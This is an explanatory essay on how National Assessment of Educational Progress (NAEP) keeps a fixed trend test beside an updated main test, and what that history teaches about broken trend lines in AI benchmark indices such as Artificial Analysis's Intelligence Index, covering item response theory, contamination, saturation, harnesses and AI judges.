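# A fixed trend test beside an updated main test: NAEP's two assessments and the tracking of AI capabilities

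## Why a trend line breaks when the test changes

Schools and AI evaluators both track progress by giving a test, giving it again later, and comparing the scores. The comparison depends on the test staying the same, but a test that never changes gradually becomes less relevant to what people want to know. The US government's National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) handles this conflict by running two tests of reading and mathematics. It keeps one nearly unchanged so that recent scores can be compared with those from the 1970s, and revises the other to follow current teaching. AI evaluators face the same conflict, but it arises much faster.

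Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, combines a model's results on several tests into one number called the Intelligence Index. The Substack writer datamager wanted to know how much the best model had improved since January 2025, and found that the top score on the index was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later. Read as a trend, these scores would mean that the best AI had got worse.

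Both figures are close to what the firm published at the time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-5 in first place on 7 August 2025 with 68, a point below datamager's number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took a narrow lead with 61 on 24 July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Two weeks later the firm updated one of the tests and replaced the AI models that grade the answers on three others, after which Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same Claude Opus 5 at 63. The top score therefore fell from 68 to 63 between August 2025 and August 2026, a smaller drop than datamager's but one that still needs explaining.

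The models had improved a great deal. The *GPT-5* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, ranks GPT-5 first of 136 models at its release and 71st of 242 now. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of conceptual reasoning, GPT-5 scored 10%, and the best score is now 96%.

The test had changed. The index is a weighted average, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology, so its level depends on which tests it includes. Suppose a model scores 90 on a test that carries a quarter of the weight. If the firm replaces that test with a harder one on which the model scores 30, the model's index score falls by 15 points even though the model hasn't changed. The firm made such swaps repeatedly. Only four of the eight tests behind GPT-5's score were still in the index in the summer of 2026, and they made up 32% of it under the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. By the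 end of October, none of the eight remained in its original form.

The steepest fall came in January 2026, when the firm replaced three older tests with harder ones. The top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's news report *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. It then rose to the low sixties as better models came out, which is where datamager found it.

Claude Opus 5 shows how changing the test can change the same model's score. It scored 61 in July 2026 and 63 in August, then 51 in September after Artificial Analysis made the index harder again. Under version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* page gives it 44. The top score is now 65, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page records for a model from November 2026. Comparing the published scores of August's leader and November's would show a gain of two points, from 63 to 65, but on the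 same version of the index the gain is 21 points, from 44 to 65.

Adding a constant to the later scores wouldn't help either, because each model loses a different amount, depending on how well it does on the tests that were removed and added. Between July and September, Claude Opus 5 lost 10 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12, falling from 59 to 47.

### Keeping the test or changing it

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators give to many models and mark by a set rule. A score sums up how a model did, often as the percentage of items it got right. A scale is the system of units in which evaluators report scores, and a trend line is a series of scores from different dates on one scale. The meaning of a percentage score depends on the items, even though percentages look like a fixed scale. For example, 60% on a hard test is a greater achievement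 than 60% on an easy one. Artificial Analysis kept reporting its index in the same units while the items that gave those units their meaning changed.

A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure, as distinct from the items they use to measure it. A revision can make a test harder without changing the construct, or it can change both. Revisions to the Intelligence Index changed both. In August 2025 it consisted largely of exam questions, programming problems and tests of following instructions. By June 2026, half its weight came from three benchmarks of "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with software tools. A drop in scores between those dates reflects both the added difficulty and the change in construct, and readers cannot separate the two effects from the total score alone.

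Artificial Analysis had reasons for each choice it made about its index. In September 2026 the firm wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" while several major models came out (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then decided that models were advancing too quickly to wait any longer, and issued three substantial revisions in eight weeks. It dropped one benchmark, IFBench, in June because the leading models' scores no longer differed enough, and another, GPQA Diamond, in September for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general pattern in which tests that their makers expected to stay difficult for years now last months. An unchanged index would have kept the trend line formally intact while becoming less and less informative about the best models. The revisions kept the index informative about current models, but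 its scores could no longer be compared with last year's.

An AI trend line can break in three ways. Revision changes a test's items, weights or marking, so that later scores mean something different from earlier ones. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or their answers, which lets the model score above its real ability.

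Only revising the test causes a visible jump in the trend line. A saturated test flattens the line, which a reader may mistake for a slowdown in AI. A contaminated test makes the line rise too fast. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that the score then reflects memorised answers as well as real skill, and that progress on the benchmark increasingly differs from progress in the underlying ability.

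The usual fix for saturation or contamination also changes the test. Evaluators replace a saturated test with a harder one, and a leaked test with one whose questions or answers they keep private. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its index based on such private material to 40% in early September 2026, then raised it to 45% later that month and to 60% in October. These changes made the index harder to game, but each one also changed the scores.

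### Separating ability from difficulty

Educational testers have long had a way to describe what a raw score mixes together. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. A common version gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The slope a describes how sharply that chance rises around this point. For a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty, the probability is 62% if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2. An item with a steep slope distinguishes well between test-takers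 just below its difficulty and those just above it.

A small example with invented numbers reproduces the puzzle of the index. Let a be 1 throughout. An earlier model has ability 1 and a later, better one has ability 1.5. The old test consists of items of difficulty 0 and the new test of items of difficulty 1. The formula then gives these expected scores:

| | Old test (b = 0) | New test (b = 1) |
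|---|---|---|
| Earlier model (θ = 1) | 73% | 50% |
| Later model (θ = 1.5) | 82% | 62% |

The later model is clearly better on either test. But if the evaluator publishes the earlier model's result on the old test and the later model's on the new one, the top score falls from 73 to 62. The real index similarly fell from 73 to 50, then rose to about 61.

The same formula shows why a saturated test barely distinguishes strong models. On an item of difficulty 0, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 lifts the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73%, but an equal rise from 5 to 6 lifts it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. On a test of a hundred such items, the better model would get less than one more right on average, a difference too small to tell from chance. Items far too hard for every model don't distinguish them either, since all the models fail them.

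Contamination distorts scores differently, because a model that has memorised an answer will get the item right whatever its ability. Suppose the earlier model should score 50% on the new test, but a fifth of the items had leaked into its training data. It answers all of those correctly and half of the rest, for a total of 60%. An evaluator who trusts the formula would infer an ability of about 1.4 instead of 1, and would rate the model almost level with its better successor. Esposito and Zhang combine the two effects in one expression, in which an item separates the best systems most sharply when its difficulty matches their capability, and loses that power in proportion to how far developers or their models have already been exposed to it. They add that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, so these items tend to lose their power for both reasons.

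IRT does not repair a broken trend line by itself, because its formula uses only the difference θ − b. If every ability and every difficulty rose by the same amount, the predicted answers would not change. So when an evaluator gives new models an entirely new test, they cannot tell from the results whether the models are stronger or the items easier. To tell which, the evaluator needs either a set of items that appears in both tests or a set of test-takers who sit both. According to datamager, the SAT, the American college entrance exam, uses shared items to keep its scores comparable as its questions change.

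The second option is unusually attractive for AI, because a stored model can take a new test years later without having learned anything in between. Datamager used it to rebuild the index from Artificial Analysis's published results, on an open-ended scale that puts OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 at 1200. GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a year later, scores 1900, so data that had seemed to show a decline now show a steady climb. The exact figures deserve some caution, because this is one writer's reconstruction and the code is not yet public, but the direction agrees with Epoch AI's ranking. The formula also assumes, implicitly, that one number θ can represent a model's ability on both exam questions and agentic work. That assumption may fail where the construct has changed, and adjusting for difficulty will not fix it.

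### NAEP's answer

NAEP uses its Long-Term Trend assessment to measure progress over a long period and main NAEP to measure knowledge and skills against the most current curricula and standards. NAEP tests nationally representative samples of students and reports average scores and the share of students who reach certain levels. It does not give students individual scores. Because the Long-Term Trend assessment samples students by age, main NAEP samples them by grade, and the two use different questions, their results are not directly comparable.

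AI evaluation has begun to move in this direction. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Progress Index to follow capability over time on one continuous scale, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which is meant to reflect how people use models today. For decades, NAEP has kept a trend test as nearly unchanged as possible while updating a main test to follow what currently matters, but the average ability of its test-takers changes only slightly from one assessment to the next. Can the same split keep AI trend lines unbroken?

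## How NAEP came to run two tests

NAEP began testing in 1969 as a single programme. Its designers planned to repeat a core of questions to measure change, and to replace the others as ideas about what people should know developed (Stedman, 2009, *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*). Over the next twenty years, NAEP split these two jobs between separate tests, partly because of how it reported its results and partly because of one set of results that hardly anyone believed.

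### Reporting results question by question

NAEP's designers wanted to publish individual questions with the percentage of people who answered each one correctly, rather than test scores, according to Haertel (2016), whose *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* traces the history of both tests. Lee Cronbach, a psychologist who helped plan NAEP, compared the idea to opinion polling, with newspapers printing the questions and the results.

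This made change easy to measure on any one question, since testers could ask it again a few years later and compare the percentages. But NAEP never reused a question after publishing it. Publication seemed to matter, because Stedman notes that scores in the 1970s were higher on published questions, an early form of contamination. NAEP published about half the questions from its first mathematics test, in 1972–73, and about a third of those from its second, in 1977–78. If the second release drew equally on old and new questions, only about a third of the original questions were still secret after two rounds.

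Hundreds of separate percentages were also hard to take in. Cronbach later said the scheme had "collapsed of its own weight". NAEP began to report averages over groups of questions on similar skills, but the groups changed whenever it published some questions and wrote replacements. An average could therefore fall because the new questions were harder, as the Intelligence Index did in January 2026.

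NAEP could avoid this by comparing only the questions two tests shared, but each release left fewer of them. Haertel says this shrinking pool was one of the main reasons for the calls to redesign NAEP in the early 1980s.

### The 1983 redesign

In March 1983 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, took over NAEP from a consortium of states and rebuilt it around IRT. Under the original plan, each question was interesting for its own sake, but ETS treated questions as interchangeable signs of an underlying ability, such as reading proficiency. It could then replace some questions without losing the trend, because IRT placed new and old questions on the same difficulty scale. ETS reported the results as average scores from 0 to 500.

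The model needed data on how students' answers to different questions were related, and the old procedure supplied very little. In some subjects, a tape recording had played the instructions and questions aloud and set the pace, so everyone in a room needed the same booklet. Different booklets had almost no questions in common. ETS dropped the tape from its new test and grouped the questions into blocks, with two or three blocks in each booklet. Each block appeared at the beginning, middle and end of different booklets, and every pair of blocks appeared together in at least one. Staff then stacked the booklets in rotation so that students in the same room received different ones. Every question, and every pair of questions, therefore went to a random cross-section of students.

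The new method immediately had a problem. Many students answered every question in their booklets correctly, and the IRT formula gives no usable ability estimate for a perfect score, because a higher θ always makes such a score more likely and the best-fitting θ is therefore infinite. Others did worse than they would have by guessing. ETS could estimate ability only for the remaining students, who were not a random sample of the country. Robert Mislevy, one of the statisticians on the project, saw that NAEP did not need individual scores, since it reported only on groups. ETS therefore estimated how ability was distributed within groups of students and represented each student by several plausible scores instead of one.

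Some of NAEP's founders disliked the result. Ralph Tyler, who had led much of the original planning, complained that ETS had thrown away years of public work on what the tests should cover. Two other critics called the new reading scale "a fiction". Stedman has some sympathy with them but considers the scale scores a workable way to follow trends. He cites NAEP reports in which scale scores and percentages correct moved in similar ways.

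ETS also had to place the results of the 1970s on the new scales. It could do this for reading back to 1971, and for mathematics back to 1978, by using questions that the old and new tests shared. The 1973 mathematics test had too few questions in common with the later ones. For that year, NAEP assumed that a group's average scale score depends on p, the share of questions it answers correctly, through

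average scale score = c + d × ln(p / (1 − p))

where c and d are constants for each age. NAEP assumed that this relationship held in every test year, which allowed it to turn the 1973 percentages into scale scores. The first point on the mathematics trend line is therefore an extrapolation, and NAEP advises caution in comparing it with later years.

The first trend report after the redesign came out in September 1985. It showed that American students were generally reading better in 1984 than in 1971, but that younger students had stopped improving over the previous four years, as Olson (1985) wrote in *Reading Skills Up but Leveling Off, Report Finds*.

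### Bridge samples

Comparing scores across the redesign was risky even with shared questions, because students might do better or worse without a recorded voice guiding them through the booklet. So in 1984 ETS gave the reading test to a large sample of students under the new design and to smaller samples under the old one, with the tape, the old kind of booklet and the old calendar. Under that calendar, 13-year-olds took the test in the autumn, 9-year-olds in the winter and 17-year-olds in the spring.

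Albert Beaton of ETS called the smaller groups "bridge" samples because they connected the new test to students' past performance. They let ETS improve the test and still compare results with earlier years, but they made the programme more complicated. ETS did the same for mathematics in 1986. The smaller data collection became the LTT, and the larger one became known as main NAEP.

Historians of NAEP date the split differently. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* puts it after the 1985–86 tests, while Stedman attributes it to decisions a new governing board made after 1988. Haertel explains how they can both be partly right. ETS began to collect the two sets of data separately in 1984, but it kept a single scale for each subject until the end of the decade, and its reports showed the public a single trend line for each group of students.

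### The reading anomaly of 1986

ETS changed the test again for 1986. Messick (1985) listed the main changes in *The 1986 NAEP Design*: a new definition of the age groups, one testing period in the spring instead of three spread over the school year, and four subjects, including computer competence. He warned that these changes would make it harder to link the results to past data.

The average reading score for 17-year-olds fell sharply from its 1984 level, and the average for 9-year-olds fell by less, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, said that if drops of this size were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported several reasons to doubt the drops. The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal, as did the scores in other subjects. NAEP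 officials also asked commercial test publishers and state testing offices about their own reading scores, which had not fallen.

NAEP held back its trend report and looked for a mistake. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the test, and they could not estimate from their data how much those changes mattered. Officials also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, but did not find an explanation there.

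The US Education Department appointed an outside panel of fifteen experts, chaired by Edward Haertel, who later wrote the 2016 history. Rothman (1988) described its findings in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more questions about their backgrounds. The panel thought such changes might have hurt weaker readers especially, since the gap between low and high scorers was much wider in 1986. It also suspected the 1984 scores had been unusually high. Tougher graduation requirements may have led more weak students to drop out for a time, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained.

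Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher at Harvard and a member of the panel, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and resulted from changes in teaching, including a move away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to produce such a fall in two years.

To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students in 1988. Students tested in the same year should have the same ability on average, so a difference between the samples would have to come from the versions. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presents the analysis. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the analysis showed that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then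 returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The original results had shown a small rise for 13-year-olds, which the analysis revised to a small fall.

The declines were most likely larger because ETS had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. Some questions had moved within the booklets, and different questions now came before them. Testers call the results of such changes context effects. Mazzeo and von Davier explain in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design* that a question's position and the material around it can make it easier or harder, and that testers can rarely predict when this will happen.

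In the IRT formula, a context effect changes a question's difficulty b without changing its wording. Suppose a question has difficulty 0 and slope 1, so that a student of ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. ETS moves it to the end of the booklet, where students are tired, and its difficulty rises to 0.2. The same student now has a 45% chance. An analyst who still uses the old difficulty will conclude that the student's ability has fallen by 0.2.

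The explanation is probably right but far from complete. Zwick and colleagues wrote that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 reading scores out of its trend report. The slight decline that remained gave Chall's view a little support, but gradual changes in teaching do not easily explain a full recovery by 1988.

Beaton drew a rule from the affair: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." He admitted that following it exactly was "impossible in actual practice", but the rule changed how NAEP worked. Zwick and colleagues recommended that new questions count towards long-range trends only after NAEP had used them in two consecutive assessments. A new contract required ETS to field-test any design change before adopting it. Mazzeo and von Davier report that NAEP now assumes any change could matter unless it has evidence to the contrary. It repeats whole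 groups of questions intact and runs a bridge study when it wants to change something that could affect the context.

NAEP caught the problem because the reading ability of a whole country rarely changes much in two years. The best AI models can improve enormously in that time, so a distortion caused by a changed test could easily pass for progress or hide it.

### Separate frameworks and separate scales

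The anomaly gave NAEP a reason to keep one test stable, at about the same time as pressure grew to make the other more ambitious. In 1988 Congress created the National Assessment Governing Board to set NAEP's policy, and the board introduced new frameworks, the documents that define what each test covers.

The new 1990 mathematics test differed greatly from its predecessor, and the 1992 version was nearly twice as large. Students solved open-ended problems, used calculators on some questions, and worked with rulers, protractors and other objects on parts of the test. The new 1992 reading test used texts written for ordinary readers instead of for a test, and required students to analyze them in depth. Students spent well over half their time writing answers in their own words.

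These revisions changed what the tests measured as well as how difficult they were, and NAEP built new scales for main NAEP and started new trend lines rather than continuing the old ones. The new lines began in 1990 for mathematics and in 1992 for reading. The LTT kept its 1980s scales, and its content still followed the objectives NAEP had drawn up for the 1979–80 reading test and the 1981–82 mathematics test.

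Main NAEP has trend lines too, and it has mostly kept them through revisions. For example, the board updated the reading framework in 2002 and 2009 without breaking the trend line. The exception is grade 12 mathematics, where NAEP started a new line in 2005. NAEP revises the main test's content only about once a decade.

### The two tests compared

The table below combines a side-by-side comparison that NAEP published in 2009 with newer details of the 2025 LTT.

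| | Long-Term Trend (LTT) | Main NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Reading content | Finding specific information, making inferences, identifying the main idea | The same basic skills, plus complex inferences about themes and comparisons of several texts |
| Mathematics content | Basic facts and formulas, calculation on paper, everyday problems with time and money | Basic skills, plus problem solving and reasoning in every topic |
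| Item types | Mostly multiple choice, with some written answers | Multiple choice, short answers and extended answers; students may have to explain their work |
| Passage length | Short passages, three or four in each 15-minute section | Longer passages or pairs of passages |
| Students | Ages 9, 13 and 17; only 9 and 13 in 2025 | Grades 4, 8 and 12 |
| Testing window | October–December at age 13, January–March at age 9, March–May at age 17 | Late January to early March |
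| Frequency | Irregular; since 2012, in 2020, 2022 (age 9), 2023 (age 13) and 2025 | Every two years in reading and mathematics |
| Format | Paper | Digital |
| Score scale | 0–500, set in 1984 for reading and 1986 for mathematics | Separate scales, 0–500, except 0–300 for grade 12 mathematics |
| Level of reporting | The nation and groups of students within it | The nation, states and some urban districts |

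The LTT relies heavily on short tasks. Of the 78 reading questions for 9-year-olds in 2025, 75 were multiple choice. Haertel concludes from the published sample questions that the LTT covers material schools still expect students to learn but largely leaves out the more advanced topics and more complex kinds of thinking.

The similar scales make it tempting to compare scores from the two tests, which NAEP tells users not to do.

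Main NAEP began moving to tablets in 2017, but students still take the LTT on paper, as NAEP's *Key Findings 2025 Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2026) notes. In 2025, some students ticked or circled the answer ovals instead of filling them in, and the scoring machine recorded their answers as missing. NAEP had people check every booklet in which more than 10% of the multiple-choice answers seemed to be missing and record what each student had meant to choose.

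### What the trend test found in 2025

NAEP published the latest LTT results on 10 June 2026. They come from nationally representative samples of 7,400 to 8,200 students for each age and subject, and show quite different patterns for younger and older children.

NAEP's *Scores for 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics in 2025* reports that the average score of 9-year-olds rose by 4 points in both subjects between 2022 and 2025. The gains came from lower-scoring students. The average reading score returned to about its level in 2020, just before the pandemic, but the mathematics score was still 4 points below its 2020 level. Scores in both subjects were higher than those of 9-year-olds in the early 1970s.

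Scores for 13-year-olds did not change significantly between 2023 and 2025 and remained below those of 2020 in both reading and mathematics. Their average reading score was not significantly different from that of 1971. Their average mathematics score was still higher than in 1973, but *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that 13-year-olds have lost most of the 21 points they gained between 1978 and 2012. The weakest students now do no better than the weakest students did in 1978.

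Only the LTT can support the comparison with 1971, because main NAEP's reading trend begins in 1992. Main NAEP can show that scores had fallen recently, but not that 13-year-olds were back at their 1971 level.

"Not significantly different" means that any gap between the two averages is small enough to be due to chance in the choice of students, so the averages may still differ. The LTT also tests different children each time, so it compares one generation of 13-year-olds with another and does not track how particular children developed. It cannot establish causes either, because NAEP is not a controlled experiment. Carrillo points out that the 9-year-olds were only four when the pandemic began and missed little early schooling, whereas the 13-year-olds were in second or third grade. This fits the pattern, but the decline among 13-year-olds had begun before the pandemic.

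The flat line since 1971 also covers only the skills the LTT measures: finding information in short texts, drawing inferences from them and identifying their main ideas. It does not show whether students have become better or worse at comparing longer texts, a skill tested by main NAEP. The next main NAEP reading and mathematics results will come out in early 2027, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9 and 13-Year-Olds* (2026).

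## What it means to keep a test unchanged

The finding that 13-year-olds in 2025 read about as well as those of 1971 depends on both groups having taken much the same test. Officials have often said that they did. Stedman collected the two statements that follow and shows that both are false. In 2004 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wrote that NAEP had used the same mathematics questions since 1973. In 2005 the US education secretary, Margaret Spellings, described the LTT as "using the same exact test in reading and mathematics for over 30 years".

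NAEP did keep something constant, though, or it could not have reported a trend. The items, the construct, the conditions of testing and the reporting scale are separate parts of a test, and a tester can hold any one of them constant while another changes.

### Four layers of a test

Suppose students taking a calculation test have to multiply 17 by 24 on paper. If next year's test has the same question but allows calculators, the item is the same but the conditions have changed. The construct has changed too, because the question now measures whether students can use a calculator. If students instead have to multiply 18 by 23 on paper, the item is new but the construct is the same. If the testers report scores from 0 to 500 instead of percentages, only the scale has changed.

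| Layer | In NAEP | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Questions and reading passages | Questions, tasks and the files that come with them |
| Construct | The skills listed in NAEP's content objectives | The ability the benchmark is meant to measure, such as scientific reasoning |
| Conditions | Instructions, booklets, time limits, calculators, testing dates | Prompt, tools, token budget, number of attempts, any AI judge |
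| Scale | Points from 0 to 500 | Percentages, ratings or index points |

NAEP's history includes several of these combinations. When ETS put the results of the 1970s on its new scale, it changed the scale without changing students' answers. In the 1986 reading anomaly, the testing conditions changed, but many questions kept their wording. Conditions can also preserve the construct a test measures. NCES, the federal statistics office that runs NAEP, notes that students may not use calculators on the LTT's mathematics test, which is meant to measure calculation on paper, among other things.

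### How far the LTT stayed the same

The questions changed most. For 17-year-olds, NAEP first based its reading trend from 1971 to 1975 on 85 questions. In 1980 it dropped 14 of them for bias and stereotyping and recalculated the earlier results on the remaining 71. It then compared 1980 with 1984 on 53 shared questions, and 1984 with 1988 on a different selection of 87 questions from the 1984 test. Comparing 1971 with 1988 therefore means linking several comparisons, each based on its own set of questions.

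The sets of mathematics questions varied even more. According to Stedman, NAEP used 61 questions to compare 17-year-olds in 1973, 1978 and 1982, but 383 to compare 1978 with 1982 alone. Haertel gives 61 for the second comparison as well, which makes the link between those two years look weaker than it was. NAEP measured the trend with 94 questions in 1986, 287 for much of the 1990s and 132 in 1999.

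These counts don't prove that students saw a new test each time, because analysts can leave out questions that students still answered. Haertel says NAEP used virtually the same test forms throughout the 1990s. Even so, in 1994 it treated three of the 195 reading questions as new because they no longer seemed to work as they had before, which can happen even when the wording stays the same.

What NAEP set out to measure also changed during the 1970s. The first mathematics objectives, published in 1970, listed 78 goals for 17-year-olds, including calculating with a slide rule and knowing nail sizes. They sorted the content into 17 areas. NAEP cut these to five for the 1977–78 test and allowed calculators on some questions, then added technology and estimation for 1981–82. In reading, the 1970 objectives covered literary terms, library card catalogues and the rhetorical techniques of demagogues.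 The next set was based on a narrow view of what reading lessons teach, and the one after that combined reading with literature.

NAEP then stopped revising the LTT's content, so Haertel dates it to 1979–80 for reading and 1981–82 for mathematics. Stedman dates the fixed frameworks to the mid-1980s, following NAEP's own trend reports of the 1990s. Either way, the LTT measures students of the early 1970s against a later idea of what they should have learned, and Stedman thinks this gave students of the 1980s an advantage.

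Even the fixed objectives are only an approximate guide to what the test measures. ETS could fit only some of the old questions to its statistical model, and Haertel warns that those may not fully represent the objectives. A description of the mathematics test from 2011–12 closely follows the 1981–82 document, but it omits technology and divides the questions among topics in different proportions.

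In 2004 NAEP stopped using the tape recording in its trend test, removed "I don't know" as an answer choice, and allowed extra time and other help for students with disabilities and those still learning English. It also tried out replacement questions for the first time in two decades, and used some of them in 2008 and 2012. NAEP ran the old and new versions side by side to measure how the changes affected scores, but it still advises caution in comparing results since 2008 with those from before the revision.

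The people who wrote the new questions had no full framework, so they tried to "reverse-engineer" the test's intended content from the old objectives and the surviving questions. Haertel could find no document for the LTT comparable to main NAEP's frameworks, and argues that one would be enormously helpful. He cites a 2006 comparison of the two tests by Dickinson and colleagues, who concluded that choosing main NAEP questions to match the LTT's content would be "difficult if not impossible" without such a framework.

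NAEP revises the main test to change what it covers, but it replaced LTT questions in the hope of covering the same things. Stedman therefore goes a little too far in arguing that after 2004 the LTT no longer differed fundamentally from main NAEP, since NAEP now revises both and uses bridge studies to connect the versions. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether the new LTT questions cover the same things as the old ones, because no detailed definition of those things exists.

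NAEP has protected the scale most carefully. It analyses each new set of LTT results together with the previous set for the same age, then links them to the scale it established in the 1980s. It also describes what students can typically do at 150, 200, 250, 300 and 350 points. To write these descriptions, specialists searched the 1984 reading test and the 1986 mathematics test for questions that students at one level would probably get right and students at the level below would probably get wrong. The description of a 250 score in 2025 is therefore still based on questions from the 1980s.

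Keeping the items fixed would not have guaranteed a better trend. The LTT once included writing, and NAEP used the same 12 writing tasks in six assessments between 1984 and 1996, so the writing test changed less than the reading and mathematics tests. Yet the average score for eighth-graders fell from 264 in 1988 to 257 in 1990, rose to 274 in 1992 and fell to 265 in 1994. NAEP eventually dropped the writing test because weaknesses in its design made the results unstable.

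NAEP's public statements about the LTT have slowly become more accurate. In 2009, NAEP still described the test's content as "relatively unchanged since first administration". It later made that claim only for the years since 1990 and acknowledged that the tests of the 1970s and 1980s had followed changes in the curriculum. In May 2026, NAEP wrote that the LTT does "not evolve" with curricula or teaching practices, which is fair for recent decades. The evidence supports the modest claim that since the 1980s NAEP has measured roughly the same skills on the same scale, using sets of questions that overlap from one test to the next. Comparisons with 1971 are weaker but still much better than having none.

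### The same layers in AI evaluation

AI evaluators can preserve items more easily than NAEP can, because copied files don't wear out. Artificial Analysis keeps its own copies of every dataset it uses, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But items that depend on the outside world are harder to keep unchanged. Models taking GDPval-AA, the firm's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, can search the live web, which changes every day. AA-Briefcase, its test of long business projects, runs in a software environment with no internet access, so a model tested next year could have exactly the same materials as one tested today.

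The construct is harder to identify, and a benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to it. Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer. Version 2.1 had 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security, and version 4.0 has 66 tasks in the same five fields. The two versions are comparable in subject matter, much as the LTT's old and new questions are, but they may not measure the same ability.

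Keeping the items fixed does not establish what a test measures either. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. A statistical model with one general ability and a separate factor for each benchmark best fitted the pattern of right and wrong answers. Some questions were still more closely related than this statistical model could explain. A total score can therefore combine general ability, skills specific to one benchmark and side effects of the testing method, in unknown proportions. Two models can reach the same score in different ways, and a later model can score higher without improving much at the ability the benchmark is named after.

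AI evaluators have the most trouble with conditions. A model takes a test inside a harness, which consists of the software, prompts, tools and limits it runs with. The harness determines whether the model can run code, how many steps it may take and what happens when its working memory fills up. GDP.pdf, made by the company Surge AI, tests reasoning about long documents. Artificial Analysis uses the same 100 tasks as Surge, but it gives models extracted text and page images instead of the original file, and uses a different AI judge. It warns that its scores and Surge's are not directly comparable.

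A testing rule can stay the same while the conditions it sets change with the models. Artificial Analysis limits ordinary models to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer, but it lets reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use as many as their developers permit. If developers raise that maximum, newer reasoning models get a larger budget under the same rule.

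The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. In AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test, models try each question five times, and Artificial Analysis calculates three scores. If a model has a 60% chance of success on every question and its attempts are independent, the scores would be:

| What counts as success | Expected score |
|---|---|
| A single attempt is correct | 60% |
| At least one of five attempts is correct | 99% |
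| All five attempts are correct | 8% |

The firm uses the strictest of these scores as its main one, because an analyst is useful only if people can rely on the answers without checking them. That choice is reasonable, but a trend line that switched from one score to another would be meaningless.

Artificial Analysis runs most of its agentic tests in its own harness, Stirrup, and gives every model the same tools and limits. This makes a ranking fair on a given day. Measuring a trend also requires keeping the harness the same from year to year, and the firm has been less strict about that. When it revised GDPval-AA in June 2026, the changes it listed included a better-equipped software environment, a new panel of judges, a new turn limit and a new zero point for the ratings, but no new tasks.

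### What happens when a judge retires

Many AI benchmarks need another AI model to mark the answers. This judge can be strict or lenient, like a human examiner, so changing the judge can change scores even if the answers are the same. In AA-Briefcase, three models from different companies share the marking, which reduces the advantage of a model that resembles one of its judges. Artificial Analysis always gives a particular pass-or-fail check to the same judge. Otherwise, one model might get a lenient judge on a check and its successor a strict one.

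AA-Briefcase also uses judges to compare two models' work and choose the better. The firm combines these choices with the pass-or-fail results into an Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on whom they beat. New comparisons can shift everyone's rating, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the Intelligence Index. It then converts the rating into a score between 0 and 1:

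score = (rating − 500) / 2000

The scale is fixed by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, a rating of 1000, which converts to a score of 0.25. A rating of 1500 converts to 0.5, and any rating above 2500 counts as 1. Fixing the scale this way keeps published scores from drifting, but it also preserves whatever preferences the judges had when they made their choices. The firm can also change the scale alone. In September 2026 it changed only how it calculates the ratings, which moved the scores but left the order of the models largely the same.

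A test can keep the same judge only as long as someone can run it. Most judges are commercial models that run on their developers' computers, and developers retire old models. For this reason, Artificial Analysis had to replace the judges of two tests, AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA, in the first half of 2026. The new judge in its August update was a single newer model, which the firm chose by checking its marks against human judgement. That update raised Claude Opus 5's score by two points, but it also changed another test, so the rise does not show how much the new judge contributed.

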